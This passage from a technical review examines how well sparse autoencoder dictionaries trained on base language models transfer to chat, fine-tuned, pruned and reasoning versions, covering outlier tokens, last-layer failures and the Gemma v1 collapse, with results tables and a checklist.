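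| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Replies | Base | 30 | 57.0% | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Prompts | Chat | 31 | 67.1% | 4.20 | 2.35 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Prompts | Base | 58 | 55.3% | 4.20 | −0.51 |

On Mistral's replies, the two dictionaries perform similarly. The chat dictionary explains 4.7 points more of the variance than the base dictionary and adds 0.03 less loss. Both do much worse on the replies than on the Pile. The chat dictionary explains 14.8 points less of the variance, the base dictionary explains 11.2 points less, and both add more than three times as much loss.

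As in the tests by Galichin and colleagues, unfamiliar text did more damage than the change of model. The chat dictionary dropped almost 15 points on its own model, so transfer can't have caused that drop. Lower variance in the replies doesn't explain it either, since the dictionary's squared error also rose by about three-quarters.

The added loss on replies is also more serious than it looks. A model predicts its own output very well, so the loss without a splice is only 0.16, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 85% for each token. Splicing in the chat dictionary lowers that probability to about 63%, and splicing in the base dictionary lowers it to about 61%. Both dictionaries therefore lose a good deal of Mistral's behaviour when it composes a reply, and the transferred base dictionary loses only slightly more.

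On the Pile, the base dictionary added less loss to the Qwen chat model than the chat dictionary did, even though it explained far less of the variance. One possible reason is that the base dictionary removed some effects of chat training, which made the model better at predicting web text. On Qwen's replies, where chat training ought to help, the base dictionary added more loss than the chat dictionary (0.69 compared with 0.58), which fits this explanation. It isn't proof, because the base dictionary also used fewer latents on the replies (30 compared with 43), which would raise its added loss in any case.

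The loss results on prompts are erratic. The base dictionary improves Qwen's predictions, while the chat dictionary, which explains more of the variance, raises the loss by 2.35. Lieberum and colleagues' point also applies here, since neither model had learned to predict prompts well. Explained variance doesn't depend on how well a model predicts prompts, and it is higher for the chat dictionaries by 10.3 points on Mistral and 11.8 on Qwen. Both gaps are larger than on the replies, so a base dictionary apparently misses more when the chat model reads a request than when it writes the answer.

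### The layer nearest the output

Most of these tests stop well before the end of the network. The 2024 tests on Mistral used one layer, halfway through the model. Lieberum and colleagues had no chat dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B past a layer about three-quarters of the way through. Galichin and colleagues' "late" layer is at a similar depth in most of their models, but in Gemma 2 2B it is layer 17 of 26, only two layers after their "middle" layer. Their finding that transfer works at all depths therefore doesn't cover the final layers.

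He and colleagues tested their dictionaries through the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, layer 31, which was the only layer where they clearly got worse on the chat model. They note that layers near the output may be interesting but don't investigate further. Without a chat dictionary for that layer, it is hard to tell how much of the failure comes from transfer. Even on the base model, the loss their dictionaries add grows with depth. Across the variants they plot, it ranges from about 0.09 to 0.21 at layer 7 and from about 0.3 to 0.54 at layer 23, so a dictionary at layer 31 may add a lot of loss on any version of the model.

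*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison with a test on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model. Most language models generate one token at a time from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with masked positions and fills them in over many steps, using the text on both sides of each gap.

Wang and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries with 16,000 latents on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream, using the same settings and text source for both. They trained dictionaries at layers 1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27 (the deepest), with six sparsity levels at each layer. For the transfer test, they used dictionaries trained at masked positions and measured added loss as the rise in the model's loss on the tokens it had to fill in.

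The base and instruction-tuned dictionaries had almost the same effect on the instruction-tuned model from layer 1 to layer 23, but at layer 27 the base dictionary added much more loss. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they let the model write short replies of 30 tokens in 30 steps. The gap at layer 27 makes it unlikely that the last layer is simply hard for any dictionary to reconstruct, at least in Dream.

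The Qwen3 results from He, Wang and colleagues are consistent with this. In the 1.7B chat model, dictionaries trained on that model preserved its predictions well in the first two layers, worse in layers 2 to 4, and then gradually better up to layer 27, its last. So a dictionary trained on the chat model can apparently work in the final layers. Some layers were also harder than others even without transfer, which is another reason to compare a transferred dictionary with a target-trained one at every layer.

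Wang and colleagues found no such break in the reverse direction. On Dream's base model, the dictionaries from both versions had very similar effects on the loss across all the layers, although explained variance differed visibly at layer 1. Instruction tuning may add directions to the last layer while mostly leaving the old ones in place. The instruction-tuned dictionary would then cover both models, while the base dictionary would lack the added directions. This is speculative, and the asymmetry isn't general, since the chat dictionary transferred worse than the base one on Mistral.

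None of these studies tested why the last layer is different. Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model's activations there fail to capture directions that matter for following instructions, and that these directions are used during replies. This reasonably describes the failure but doesn't explain why such directions should matter so much more at the last layer than at layer 23.

In Llama 3.1, the dictionaries kept working through layer 30 and failed at layer 31. The simplest candidate explanation is a gradual build-up of differences. If fine-tuning changes every layer's output a little, the changes add up in the residual stream, and the total difference between the two models can grow with depth. But transfer should then decline steadily, so a gradual build-up does not explain the sudden failure well.

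The position of the last layer probably matters more. After it, the model only normalises the vector and converts it into a score for each possible next token. An error in the middle of the network passes through many more layers, which may be unaffected by it or partly correct it, while an error at the end affects the prediction almost directly. The base dictionary might therefore miss no more at the last layer than elsewhere, but each omission would add more loss. If so, the gap in added loss between the two dictionaries should jump at the last layer, but the gap in FVU should not. Wang and colleagues describe their break in terms of added loss, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

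The content of the last layer may also differ more between the two models. Activations there have to determine the next token, and chat training is meant to change which tokens the model chooses. On web pages, for instance, a base model rarely has to predict the start of a refusal or the end of an assistant's reply, so a dictionary trained on those activations would have had little chance to learn the directions involved. If this is right, the failure should be concentrated on tokens where the base and chat models' predictions differ, and a tester could check by calculating the added loss separately for those tokens.

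The evidence for a break at the last layer comes from one Llama model and one diffusion model, Dream. Wang and colleagues tested nothing between layers 23 and 27 in Dream, so the break could begin before the last layer. A dictionary meant for the last few layers therefore needs to be tested on those layers, because good results from the middle of the network may not carry over.

Researchers already use transferred dictionaries on much larger models than these. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained a TopK dictionary with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using pretraining documents, and then applied it to chat conversations in fine-tuned versions of that model. The tests on open models support the choice of a middle layer, but the largest of those models has only nine billion parameters. The results for chat text also suggest that such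 a dictionary will reconstruct conversations less well than the documents it was trained on.

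## Start-of-text, newline and chat-template tokens

All the scores given so far for Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5 0.5B leave out tokens whose activations have extremely large norms, called outlier-norm activations. Fewer than one in 400 tokens are affected. Most are at the start of a text, where the tokenizer usually inserts a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, and many of the rest are line breaks. Including them lowers the base dictionary's explained variance from 60.9% to 32.2% on Mistral's chat model, and from 59.2% to −160% on Qwen's.

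### Which tokens are outliers

In those tests, the researchers scaled each model's activations to an average length of the square root of the number of entries, which is 64 for Mistral and 32 for Qwen. They then picked a threshold for each model family and listed the tokens above it.

| Model | Threshold | Share of tokens above it | Which tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B base | 50 | 0.05% | All BOS |
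| Qwen1.5 0.5B chat | 50 | 0.17% | 29% BOS, 71% other tokens in the first 10 positions |
| Gemma 1 2B base | 300 | 0.19% | All BOS |
| Gemma 1 2B chat | 300 | 0.19% | All BOS |
| Mistral-7B base | 200 | 0.19% | 63% BOS, 26% first newline, 11% paragraph symbols |
| Mistral-7B chat | 200 | 0.22% | 53% BOS, 46% newlines |

Gemma's outliers are the same kind of token before and after fine-tuning, but Qwen's and Mistral's change. In Qwen, about one token in 2,000 is a BOS outlier in both versions, so the early-position outliers are new in the chat model, which has two or three of them for every BOS token. Newline outliers are about twice as common in Mistral's chat model as in its base model.

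The tokens with extreme values vary between models. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found extreme values only on the first token in Llama 2 13B, but also on the first full stop or newline in Llama 2 7B and its chat version. According to *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral-7B has its extreme values on the first full stop when the text has no BOS token, and on the BOS token when the text starts with one. Two tests of the same model can therefore produce different outliers if only one adds BOS.

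### How and why transformers form them

A few very large entries give an outlier-norm activation its high norm. In Llama 2 7B, the largest entry is about 2,600 and the median is about 0.2, and the extreme values always appear in the same two coordinates.

Sun, Chen and colleagues changed these entries in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its prediction loss) on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity, while setting them to their average values left it at 5.47. The entries evidently act as constants that the model needs but that carry almost no information about the text. The first token is convenient for storing them because every later position can attend to it, and punctuation is convenient because it has little meaning to overwrite. In later layers these tokens attract most of the attention from other positions, so they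 are also called attention sinks.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the values arise. One or two early blocks, usually the feed-forward part of a layer, add them to the residual stream. They stay there through the middle of the network until a late block adds nearly the same values with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in layers 2 and 31 of 32. For an affected coordinate $k$, the early block's output is approximately

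$$\lambda_k\,(s^\top h)^2$$

where $h$ is the token's activation after normalisation, $\lambda_k$ is a very large number, and $s$ is a direction that all the affected coordinates nearly share. A token becomes an outlier when $h$ lines up with $s$.

The formula suggests that fine-tuning could disturb the outliers because $s^\top h$ is squared. A 1% change in $s^\top h$ changes the extreme values by about 2%, and a token only moderately aligned with $s$ in the base model could become an outlier in the chat model. Something like this may have happened at Qwen's early positions, although nobody has traced those outliers to their source.

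### What the transferred dictionary does with them

A dictionary trained on the chat model has no trouble with that model's outliers. For the base dictionary, including them changes everything except the added loss on Mistral, which rises only slightly:

| Chat model | Dictionary | Outliers | L0 | Mean squared error | Explained variance | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Chat | Excluded | 101 | 1,054 | 69.2% | 0.08 |
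| Mistral-7B | Chat | Included | 101 | 1,054 | 69.4% | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B | Base | Excluded | 126 | 1,327 | 60.9% | 0.10 |
| Mistral-7B | Base | Included | 170 | 724,350 | 32.2% | 0.14 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Chat | Excluded | 27 | 198 | 76.1% | 0.43 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Chat | Included | 28 | 198 | 76.2% | 0.43 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Base | Excluded | 18 | 344 | 59.2% | 0.24 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Base | Included | 46 | 67,934 | −160.2% | 0.70 |

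If outliers made up the same share of tokens in this test as in the breakdown above, we can work out the average squared error on a single outlier. For Mistral it is

$$\frac{724{,}350 - 0.9978 \times 1{,}327}{0.002187} \approx 331 \text{ million}$$

The square root is about 18,000, so the reconstruction is typically off by around 280 times the length of an average activation. On Qwen, the squared error per outlier is about 40 million, so the reconstruction is off by nearly 200 times the average length.

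The same calculation with L0 shows that an outlier activates about 20,000 of the Mistral dictionary's 131,000 latents and about 16,600 of the Qwen dictionary's 32,768. The reconstruction fails because these latents add up to a vector much longer than the real one.

The most likely reason is the size of the input. In these ReLU dictionaries, an ordinary activation activates only the few latents whose encoder directions it aligns with well, but one with a very large norm can activate a latent with even a slight alignment. After training on one model's outliers, the encoder keeps nearly all latents off for those particular vectors. If fine-tuning shifts an outlier by a few per cent, the shift can be as large as an ordinary activation, and the encoder was not trained on the shifted vector. A TopK dictionary could not activate thousands of latents, but it could still make its K latents far too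 strong. Briefly training these ReLU dictionaries further on the chat model fixes the problem.

On Mistral, the base dictionary's squared error is almost 700 times the chat dictionary's, but its unexplained variance is only 2.2 times as high (67.8% against 30.6%). These ratios should be equal when both dictionaries are tested on the same activations. The evaluation software evidently calculated a score for each token and then averaged the scores, which stops a few activations with large norms from dominating the result. The formula given earlier averages the errors before dividing, and would probably have put the base dictionary's explained variance far below zero.

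### Why the loss rises so much less

On Mistral, the squared error rises more than 500-fold when the outliers are included, but the added loss only goes from 0.10 to 0.14. Part of the reason is that each later block first rescales its input to a fixed length:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $n$ is the number of entries. A reconstruction that is ten times too long looks correct to the next block if it points the right way. Squared error has no upper limit, but after rescaling, the most a reconstruction can do is point in the wrong direction.

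An outlier token affects other positions only through attention. If its reconstruction still attracts attention as the original did, predictions at those positions need not change much. Zeroing Llama 2's extreme values badly hurt its performance, so the small rise on Mistral suggests that the reconstruction mostly preserved this function.

The result was worse for Qwen, where added loss rose from 0.24 to 0.70. Most of this extra loss must fall on ordinary tokens that attend to the damaged outlier tokens. The outlier tokens' own predictions can't account for it, because each would have to contribute about 270, and even zeroing the whole residual stream gives an average loss of only 13 per token.

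### When outliers make a dictionary look better

Outliers can also hide errors. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that extreme values can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). A dictionary that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score almost regardless of what it does with the rest. They therefore propose a separate score, content FVU, which is the fraction of variance unexplained after removing PC1 from both the activation and the reconstruction. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, then

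$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{content}}$$

When the error along PC1 is negligible, content FVU is the ordinary FVU divided by $1 - w_1$. Delisle and Tan's own dictionaries for the middle layer of Qwen2.5 7B explain 99.96% of the variance but leave 33% of the content variance unexplained.

These figures are for dictionaries tested on the model they were trained on, but the formula applies to transferred ones too. Suppose a dictionary like this one still reconstructs PC1 after fine-tuning, while its content FVU rises from 33% to 43%. That would be a substantial loss, but explained variance would fall only from 99.96% to 99.95%.

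If a few directions account for most of the variance in the Qwen2.5 chat models' activations, that may help explain why Galichin and colleagues' base dictionaries lost so little on them. Delisle and Tan's measurements support this idea, at least for the 7B model. Removing the first position from each passage cuts the first principal component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen2.5 7B the share stays at 99.7%. Unless Galichin and colleagues removed all the outliers, the apparent ease of transfer could be partly an artefact of the metric.

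Content FVU isn't enough when a dictionary fails on the outliers themselves, because the errors spread into every direction. Delisle and Tan saw this with Qwen Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Qwen models whose developers removed extreme activations before training. On Qwen3 8B's base model, excluding about 0.8% of tokens had opposite effects on the ordinary FVU at different layers:

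| Layer | Tokens | FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | All | 1.02 | 178 |
| 7 | Without outliers | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 18 | All | 0.23 | 20.8 |
| 18 | Without outliers | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Including outliers makes the dictionary look far worse at layer 7 and somewhat better at layer 18. A transfer score computed on all tokens can therefore understate or overstate how well the dictionary transfers, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone. Scores computed without outliers better indicate how well a dictionary handles ordinary text.

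### What the public dictionaries never trained on

Most public dictionaries were trained without special tokens, which avoids the problem. Lieberum et al. excluded BOS, end-of-text and padding tokens from Gemma Scope's training and standard metrics. He et al. excluded the beginning-of-text and end-of-text tokens from Llama Scope's training. Good transfer results with these dictionaries are therefore not evidence that they transfer well on the excluded tokens.

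A failure on those tokens isn't evidence against transfer either, since it can happen on the original model. Delisle and Tan trained a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, leaving high-norm activations out of the training data. On ordinary tokens its FVU was about the same as a standard dictionary's (0.172 compared with 0.174). On all tokens its FVU was 6.4, compared with 0.044 for the standard one, and the model's loss with the dictionary spliced in was 3.77 instead of 3.04. Someone who splices such a dictionary into a fine-tuned model at every position could easily blame fine-tuning for this damage.

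Excluding special tokens may not be enough. Even with these tokens excluded, content FVU in *Gemma Scope 2* is typically about twice the ordinary FVU. Delisle and Tan measured an ordinary FVU of between 0.05 and 0.26 across 12 of its dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* reports a much lower FVU of 0.011, even though its dictionary used fewer latents. The difference could be due to a different layer or to outliers in the test data. If outliers are the cause, the small rise in FVU after pruning is weaker evidence of robustness than it seemed.

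Chat-template tokens are the fixed markers that introduce each message in a conversation. Lieberum and colleagues added them to the training documents for their chat dictionaries, but skipped the activations on the markers before the user's message because these have much larger norms and are identical in every document. The dictionaries were trained on the markers that open the reply, but only in these documents, not in real conversations.

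Skipping tokens that never vary makes sense for training, but it may hide some of what chat fine-tuning changed. A chat model has to treat template tokens as changes of speaker, which a base model has little need to do. The template tokens that open the reply are also the last ones the model processes before it starts to answer or refuse, so chat-specific computation could plausibly happen there. One way to test this is to train a crosscoder, a single dictionary for both models, and count how many of the chat-specific latents are active mainly on template tokens. Without a separate check, a good score on the words of a conversation shouldn't be assumed to hold for the template tokens.

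### A checklist for outliers

1. Use the same BOS setting for both models, and plot the activation norms at every layer to be tested. A cutoff that works at one layer may not work at another. On Qwen3 8B, Delisle and Tan found that 20 times the median norm removed the outliers at layers 7 and 18 but removed nothing at layer 30.
2. List the outlier tokens and their positions for each model. Look closely at any that are outliers in only one of them, since the dictionary may have had no comparable activations in training.
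3. Find out which tokens the dictionary's developers excluded from training. In the main splicing test, keep the model's original activations at those positions.
4. Report L0, FVU and added loss both with and without the outliers, and give the cutoff and the formula for FVU. If PC1 still dominates after filtering, add content FVU, using the tested model's PC1 for both dictionaries.
5. Score the chat-template tokens as a separate group, even if some of them are outliers.

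## Fine-tuned models on which the whole dictionary fails

Fine-tuning can also make a transferred dictionary fail on ordinary tokens. The 2024 study of Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5 ran the same test on Google's Gemma v1 2B. It used one dictionary trained on the base version and one trained on the chat version, each with 32,768 latents, on the residual stream entering layer 9. Transfer failed in both directions, even with the outliers removed.

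| Text | Dictionary | Tested on | L0 | Explained variance | Loss without splice | Added loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | Base | Base | 39 | 77.6% | 2.11 | 0.45 | 95.63% |
| Pile | Chat | Base | 6,928 | −266,213% | 2.11 | 96.19 | −832% |
| Pile | Chat | Chat | 60 | 79.1% | 3.13 | 0.06 | 99.40% |
| Pile | Base | Chat | 219 | −1,499% | 3.13 | 6.99 | 25.32% |
| Replies | Chat | Chat | 79 | 70.8% | 0.32 | 0.40 | 96.72% |
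| Replies | Base | Chat | 371 | −4,517% | 0.32 | 19.13 | −54.10% |
| Prompts | Chat | Chat | 66 | 74.4% | 6.43 | −0.03 | 100.2% |
| Prompts | Base | Chat | 735 | −13,574% | 6.43 | 39.97 | −182% |

Each dictionary works on the model it was trained on, so a failed training run can't explain why it fails on the other. With the base dictionary spliced in, the chat model's loss on the Pile rises to 10.12, compared with 12.45 for spreading probability evenly over Gemma's 256,000 tokens. With the chat dictionary spliced in, the base model's loss reaches 98.30, which is only possible if the model puts almost all its probability on the wrong tokens.

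### How a ReLU dictionary blows up

In a ReLU dictionary, latent $i$ is active whenever $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ is positive, where $w_i$ is its encoder direction. The L1 penalty pushes this number below zero on tokens where the latent isn't useful, but there is no reward for pushing it any further. If fine-tuning moves the activation by $\delta$, the number becomes

$$w_i \cdot x + b_i + w_i \cdot \delta$$

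Latents whose pre-activations were just below zero and whose encoder directions point partly along $\delta$ now switch on, and each adds its decoder direction to the reconstruction. A latent's decoder direction usually resembles its encoder direction, so these additions also point partly along $\delta$ and build up instead of cancelling.

As a rough estimate, suppose the encoder and decoder use the same random unit vectors, and the shift activates $k$ latents that were all equally far below zero. The reconstruction then contains the shift multiplied by about $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions in the activation. Gemma v1 2B has 2,048 dimensions, so with 6,928 active latents the reconstructed shift is about 3.4 times its real length.

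The measured error was even larger. The researchers scaled activations to an average length of about 45, and the chat dictionary's root-mean-square error on the base model was 925, about 20 times that length. Learned directions cluster more than random ones do, which may explain some of the difference. A vector this long is also much larger than what the remaining layers add to the residual stream, so they are unlikely to correct it.

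### What is different about Gemma v1

Later Gemma models don't have this problem. Lieberum and colleagues transferred base dictionaries to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with little added loss. Farrell and colleagues found similar added loss on both versions of Gemma 2 2B, so small size doesn't explain the failure either. The comparison is imperfect because the Gemma 2 dictionaries use JumpReLU, whose thresholds remove weak activations. This may protect them from some of the build-up.

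Tom Lieberum of Google DeepMind found that the weights of Gemma v1 2B differ unusually strongly between the base and chat versions, compared with other fine-tuned models. The researchers who ran the transfer test say this explains the failure. The link is suggestive, but only one of the three model pairs they tested failed, so almost anything unusual about that pair would correlate with the failure equally well. The effect of a weight change on the residual stream also can't be inferred from its size alone. A better test would make different kinds of weight changes of equal size and see whether the dictionary fails on all of them.

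Another clue is that activations appear to vary much more in the chat version of Gemma v1 2B than in the base version, although the researchers had scaled both to the same average length. Dividing a dictionary's published squared error on its own model by the share of variance it leaves unexplained gives a rough estimate of this variation, about 360 for the base model and 1,450 for the chat model. The estimates differ by only about 8% between the two versions of Mistral and 15% between those of Qwen.

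Chat training therefore seems to have changed the overall distribution of Gemma's activations, perhaps including their average. A shift in the average would push the same latents above zero on nearly every token. One could test this by subtracting the chat model's average activation, adding the base model's, and running the base dictionary again.

In a comment on a forum post about transfer, a former Google employee guessed that Google trained each Gemma version separately by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The guess is unconfirmed, but if it is right, the chat model may not have inherited all of the base model's coordinates. Fitting a rotation between the two models, as McCann did for the Pythia copies, would show how much of the failure comes from a change of coordinates.

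### Models fine-tuned for code and mathematics

In that forum post, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea applied public base-model dictionaries to a Gemma v1 2B model fine-tuned on Python code and to MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics problems. The Gemma dictionary had 16,384 latents at layer 6, and the Mistral one had 65,536 at layer 8. They tested each dictionary on 256,000 tokens from its own training text, and excluded outliers when they calculated loss and explained variance.

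| Model | L0 | Explained variance | Loss without splice | Added loss | Latents that never activated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 83.4 | 68% | 1.78 | 0.15 | 0.76% |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 90.2 | 58% | 1.94 | 0.16 | 0.64% |
| Gemma v1 2B base | 53.6 | 97% | 2.65 | 0.51 | 48.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B Python | 84.7 | −1,027% | 3.29 | 4.21 | 0.1% |

The mathematics model behaves much like Mistral's chat model. The dictionary explains 10 points less of the variance, but the added loss hardly changes. This is a good sign for mathematics fine-tuning, but the test used the kind of text the dictionary was trained on, so it doesn't show how well the dictionary works when the model is solving mathematics problems.

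The dictionary fails completely on the Python model. Its L0 doesn't reveal this failure, since at 84.7 it is even lower than on the mathematics model. The last column shows that nearly half of the Gemma dictionary's latents never activated on the base model, but almost all of these did on the Python model. The Python model's activations must therefore reach regions that were rare or absent in the dictionary's training data. The revived latents are probably not the main source of the error, since none in a sample of 100 had a strength above 1.1.

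Shah, the Python model's developer, confirms in its model card that it was built on Gemma's chat version. The base dictionary already fails on that version, before any training on Python, so the failure on the Python model should not count as a second, independent one.

Kutsyk and colleagues expected the extra round of training to make transfer worse. Their figures don't show this, since the chat model had a larger added loss in the 2024 test (6.99) and a lower explained variance. But the two tests used different dictionaries and layers, so the comparison is weak. Running the layer-6 dictionary on the chat model would show how much the Python training contributed. The Python model's failure involved a different dictionary at a different layer, so the original failure is unlikely to have been a quirk of one dictionary. It is almost no evidence on whether code fine-tuning in general breaks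 transfer.

### Can activation similarity predict failure?

Kutsyk and colleagues also compared the activations of each base model and its fine-tuned version on the same tokens. The average cosine similarity was 0.669 for the Gemma pair and 0.965 for the Mistral pair. The Euclidean distances were spread around 120 for Gemma and mostly low for Mistral, but raw distances depend on how long each model's activations are. If two activations have the same length $r$ and an angle $\theta$ between them, then

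$$\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2}{r^2} = 2(1 - \cos\theta)$$

On this basis, fine-tuning moved Gemma's activations by about 66% of their squared length and Mistral's by 7%. Both measures rank the pairs correctly, but two pairs are far too few to set a cut-off.

A high cosine similarity between activations can also be misleading, because the latents may still have changed a lot. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reports that after fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B on grade-school mathematics, the activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.968 with the original ones, but the similarity of the latents' strengths was only 0.708. After training on a logical inference task, the two figures were 0.960 and 0.557. The activations were about as similar as those of the Mistral pair, but the paper didn't measure reconstruction, so these aren't necessarily transfer failures.

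One likely reason is that activations share a large component that hardly varies between tokens. If this component makes up 95% of the squared length, the rest can be unrelated in the two models and the cosine similarity will still be 0.95. Subtracting the average activation and dropping outliers before comparing would make the measure more useful.

Some similarity measures can't detect a change of coordinates. The usual linear form of centred kernel alignment (CKA) doesn't change under rotation, so a model whose activations were a rotated copy of the original's would score 1, even though the original dictionary would fail on it. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports a CKA close to 1 between an image–text model and two fine-tuned versions, and the original dictionary still reconstructed the activations with an FVU of at most 0.25.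 This fits the idea that similar activations allow transfer, but both versions had been trained with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

### Weight distance and the evidence from pruning

Weight distance takes less compute to measure, because it needs no text and no run of either model, but it is a poorer guide to whether a dictionary will transfer. Reordering the neurons inside a feed-forward layer changes the weights a lot without changing the residual stream. In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026), the overlap between the largest weight updates and the largest activation shifts varied substantially between fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 13B, depending on how they were trained.

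Pruning provides a more direct test. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* covers Gemma 2 2B as well as Gemma 3 1B, again with the official dictionaries for the unpruned models:

| Model | Pruning | FVU | L0 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 50% | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 50% | 0.077 | 4.5 | over 1 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 89.4 | 410 |
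| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 50% | 0.373 | 111.9 | 904 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude, 50% | 0.533 | 57.9 | 303,290 |

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, so it changes the weights by the smallest possible distance for a given number of deletions, and Wanda must change them more. Yet the dictionary does worse after magnitude pruning on both models, so a larger change in the weights does not always mean a worse result for the dictionary.

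Judging by perplexity, magnitude pruning leaves Gemma 2 2B useless as a language model, but the dictionary's FVU is still only 0.533. The chat version of Gemma v1 2B works well, yet the base dictionary's FVU on it is about 16. How well an old dictionary fits a model is evidently separate from how well the model performs. Deleting weights mostly weakens what the model already writes to the residual stream, while training can make it write something new.

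Gemma 2 2B is a safer comparison than Gemma 3, because outliers may make the Gemma 3 scores look too good, as Delisle and Tan describe. The pruning researchers trained their own dictionaries on the unpruned model, and these had an FVU of 0.367 even with 64 latents per token. Short training may explain part of the gap, but the researchers also rescaled every coordinate to the same variance before training, which stops a few huge coordinates from dominating the score.

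*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* compares the original dictionary with one trained on the modified model. After half of Gemma 2 2B's weights were pruned with Wanda, the original dictionary explained 86.7% of the variance in the residual stream at layer 12, and the dictionary trained on the pruned model explained 88.3%. The gap was wider for the layer's attention output (about 6 points) and feed-forward output (about 12 points).

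There is little reason to rely on a predictor for a single model, because measuring activation similarity already requires running both models, and running the dictionary as well takes almost no extra compute. Predictors are mainly useful for screening many fine-tuned models, or for deciding whether a dictionary that doesn't exist yet would be worth sharing between versions.

### Telling it apart from the special-token failure

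When only special tokens cause the failure, removing them restores the score, as it did on Qwen's chat model. On Gemma's chat model, the base dictionary's explained variance was still −1,499% after the outliers were removed.

This comparison depends on the cut-off for activation length, which was 6.6 times the average for Gemma, compared with about 3 for Mistral and 1.6 for Qwen, so some moderately long Gemma activations may have been kept. The base dictionary's average L0 of 219 on the chat model could in principle come from about 1% of tokens that each activate half of the dictionary. The chat dictionary's L0 of 6,928 on the base model cannot come from so few tokens, because even if every badly reconstructed token activated all 32,768 latents, more than a fifth of the tokens would have to be affected.

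A tester should therefore look at the error token by token. If the median error is close to the target-trained dictionary's but a few tokens have enormous errors, special tokens are the problem, and lowering the cut-off should remove it. If the median is also bad, the dictionary doesn't fit the model. Plotting cosine similarity by position also helps. In the Gemma and Python pair, it was close to 1 at the first token and fell within a few tokens to its usual, much lower level, so the ordinary activations changed direction most.

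Mistakes in the test can look like a failure of the whole dictionary. Taking activations from the wrong layer, or forgetting to scale them the way the dictionary's training activations were scaled, will ruin the reconstruction on every token. Running the same code on the base model first will catch both mistakes.

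## Models trained to reason at length

Reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning or by distillation, which here means fine-tuning on reasoning text written by a stronger model. Few researchers have published transfer tests on either kind. In the most direct test, which covers reinforcement learning, the reconstructions were modestly less accurate. Indirect evidence suggests that a base model's dictionary will miss more in distilled models.

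### Direct measurements

*SAEPO* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that uses a dictionary to decide which tokens of a solution get credit for a correct answer. The dictionary has to keep fitting as training changes the model, so the paper tests this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. It applies one dictionary, trained on general text, to the model's activations on the same solutions before and after reinforcement learning. The cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions fell from 0.957 to 0.932–0.940 on mathematics, and from 0.952 to 0.945–0.949 on code. Between 94.3% and 97.1% of the 1,000 top-ranked latents stayed the same.

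Cosine similarity makes this loss look smaller than it is. If a reconstruction is at an angle $\theta$ to the activation and has the best possible length, then

$$\frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\lVert x \rVert_2^2} = 1 - \cos^2\theta$$

On mathematics this share rises from about 8.4% to 11.6–13.1%, so the error grows by roughly 40–55%. On code it rises only from 9.4% to 9.9–10.7%. These shares are estimated from average cosines and use squared length, so they aren't FVU scores. The check also gives no figure for added loss. It is still evidence that a dictionary can keep working after reinforcement learning on a small model, without anything like the collapse on Gemma v1.

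Several groups have trained new dictionaries on reasoning models, but this isn't evidence that the old ones fail. The *Llama Scope R1* page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, lists a set by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. This model is a version of Llama 3.1 8B distilled from R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. The team used at least two text mixes. According to Neuronpedia, one combines 400 million tokens of SlimPajama, a general text collection, with 400 million of OpenR1-Math, a collection of mathematical reasoning. Another consists of 800 million tokens of OpenR1-Math. The release page gives no reconstruction scores for these dictionaries or for the base model's dictionaries.

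*Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, announced two dictionaries for the full 671-billion-parameter R1. Goodfire trained one on its own reasoning dataset and the other on OpenR1-Math. It describes them as the first public dictionaries for any model of that size. R1's base model is just as large, so there was no public base dictionary to transfer.

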